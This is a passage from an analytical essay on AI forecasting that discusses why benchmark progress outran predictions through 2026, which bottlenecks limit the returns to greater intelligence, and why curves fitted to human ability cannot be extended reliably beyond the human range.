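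| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, attributes his errors partly to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. On a log-odds scale these steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.2. New benchmarks tend to start near zero, where steady progress adds few points, so anyone who extends the early scores in a straight line will underestimate later ones.

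This artifact cannot explain most of the error on FrontierMath. Todd expected scores to rise from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% in 2030, or about 1 unit of log-odds a year. They actually rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, or about 4 units a year. Progress was also more than four times as fast as he expected when measured in percentage points, so he misjudged its speed as well as its scale.

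Todd's other reason is caution. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. For example, if a quantity doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one, it will grow 4-fold or 16-fold in 16 months. A forecaster who thinks both equally likely might predict 8-fold growth, which will be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend continues. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but his forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

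The misses are also not independent, since most depended on whether the same trend would last. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might have overestimated nearly everything. Todd's list is therefore closer to one large surprise than half a dozen separate ones, and it is weak evidence that the next 18 months will also exceed expectations.

The date of the comparison slightly favours Todd's conclusion. By October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have been proved too low, but not yet too high. For example, Todd suspects that his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies is too high, but he could not yet be sure. But a forecast of 32% on one benchmark was already clearly too low, because models had scored 94%.

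Epoch AI found that another survey's median forecasts of 2025 results on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate rather than too low. Half of the survey's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were probably less inclined to predict a slowdown. This suggests that differences in caution mattered more than how benchmarks measure progress.

Todd suspected that there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem by the end of 2027. In effect, he expected further benchmark gains to bring few discoveries, at least for a while, and he was wrong about maths. None of his explanations involves a belief that human ability stops paying off.

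Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026. Benchmark scores can therefore rise much faster than expected without the economy doing the same. This might be because companies take time to adopt new tools, or because something other than AI's capability now limits output.

### Bottlenecks that intelligence cannot remove

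A survey by METR (2025) gives some hint that forecasters expect such limits. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. When they were asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may have thought that something other than research skill would determine how fast compute grew, or they may already have expected AI to pass that test.

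Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described these limits in general terms in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He treats intelligence as one of several factors of production, like labour or land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a paper on AI with a question Amodei proposes: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

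The web page *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises the five limits in Amodei's essay: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has collected, some systems are too complex to predict, people can resist change or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics are fixed. Several limits can apply at once. Cleverer designers cannot shorten a drug trial that must follow patients for two years, and a regulator may insist on the trial even if an AI predicts the result with high confidence.

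Whether such a limit creates a plateau depends on whether intelligence can reduce the number of slow steps. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on thinking and coding and 40 on running experiments. The table shows how much faster the project becomes when AI speeds up the thinking and coding, and when better research taste also reduces the number of experiments.

| Speed of thinking and coding | Same experiments | Half as many | One tenth as many |
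|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times as fast | 2.2 times | 3.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times as fast | 2.5 times | 4.9 times | 22 times |

If the project still has to run the same experiments, it can never become more than 2.5 times as fast, so raising only the speed of thinking leads to a plateau. Better taste raises the limit by reducing the number of experiments needed. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer the objection that slow tasks will hold AI research back. Their answer is correct in principle, but its strength depends on how many experiments an AI could do without, and their evidence for that is the survey of eight people.

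Even the forecasters who expect the fastest progress assume strongly diminishing returns to speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers working 30 times as fast with the same computers would speed up progress only about 7-fold. Yudkowsky guessed in MIRI's reply that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up 50-fold. Both sides therefore accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how soon bottlenecks limit progress and how far a more capable AI could avoid them. Amodei expected AI to find ways around many limits over time, but not the laws of physics.

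Unpredictable events set a different kind of limit. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning doesn't help if the necessary information is missing. For this sort of reason, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

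Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus give an early test of a similar claim. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a statistical tie. The tie could mean that the bots have reached a limit on predictability, or that they are still improving and about to overtake good human forecasters. If the limit is real, the gap should stay near zero as models improve, whereas a clear lead for the bots would show that people had not reached the limit.

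Noahpinion argues that AI could raise productivity greatly even if it never became much smarter than people, because companies can run more copies of it by building more data centres. It could also collect practical know-how now scattered among thousands of workers, and exploit patterns too complicated for people to grasp or explain. A flat returns curve for intelligence would not refute these arguments, because they rest on quantity, speed and memory, though more copies would still have to wait for slow experiments.

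### Why corrections cannot reach beyond the observed range

Removing an artifact improves the estimate of a returns curve only over the range of ability where there are data. Thorndike's correction assumes that the same straight line relates ability to outcomes in the sample and in the wider population. Researchers can check that assumption by testing some of the people their sample left out, but they can't check it above the level of the most able person alive, because there is nobody to test.

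Even the unit of measurement, the standard deviation (SD), becomes unclear beyond the human range. If ability is normally distributed among eight billion people, the most able person is about 6.3 SDs above the mean, so an AI "9 SDs above the median" does not correspond to a position in any real population. Its meaning depends on the forecaster's assumptions about how quickly AI gains SDs and what each SD is worth, and an error in either assumption affects the forecast.

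A bend too small to matter among people can have a dominant effect on a forecast about AI. The straight line in the table has a slope of 0.5. The other two curves have a slight, steady bend that explains only 0.1% of the variance in outcomes across the population. A study of 1,000 people would usually fail to detect this bend.

| Ability (SDs above average) | Curve bends down | Straight line | Curve bends up |
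|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 18.9 |

At 2 SDs the three curves are almost identical. At 10 SDs the highest forecast is more than twice the lowest, and at 20 SDs one curve has turned down while another is almost twice as high as the straight line. With a larger human sample, researchers could measure the bend more precisely, but they could not show that it stays the same further out. The curve might also reach a limit that has no visible effect within the human range.

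Estimates of performance beyond the human range therefore need evidence from systems that have reached it. AlphaGo Zero shows that the best human Go players were not near the limit, and the Millennium Prize solution shows that more capable AI can still produce important new results in mathematics. In both fields, a system can test ideas quickly without waiting for anything in the physical world. Both results are weak evidence about the returns to greater intelligence in medicine, where trials are slow, or in politics, where many events may be unpredictable.

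Benchmark trends have the same problem, even after researchers put easy and hard tests on one scale. That scale can show that past progress was steady, but not that the next model will continue the trend. Short forecasts are safer because they go only slightly beyond the data, and because each new model adds a data point. Forecasts of AI's usefulness need their own new data from measurements of real work.
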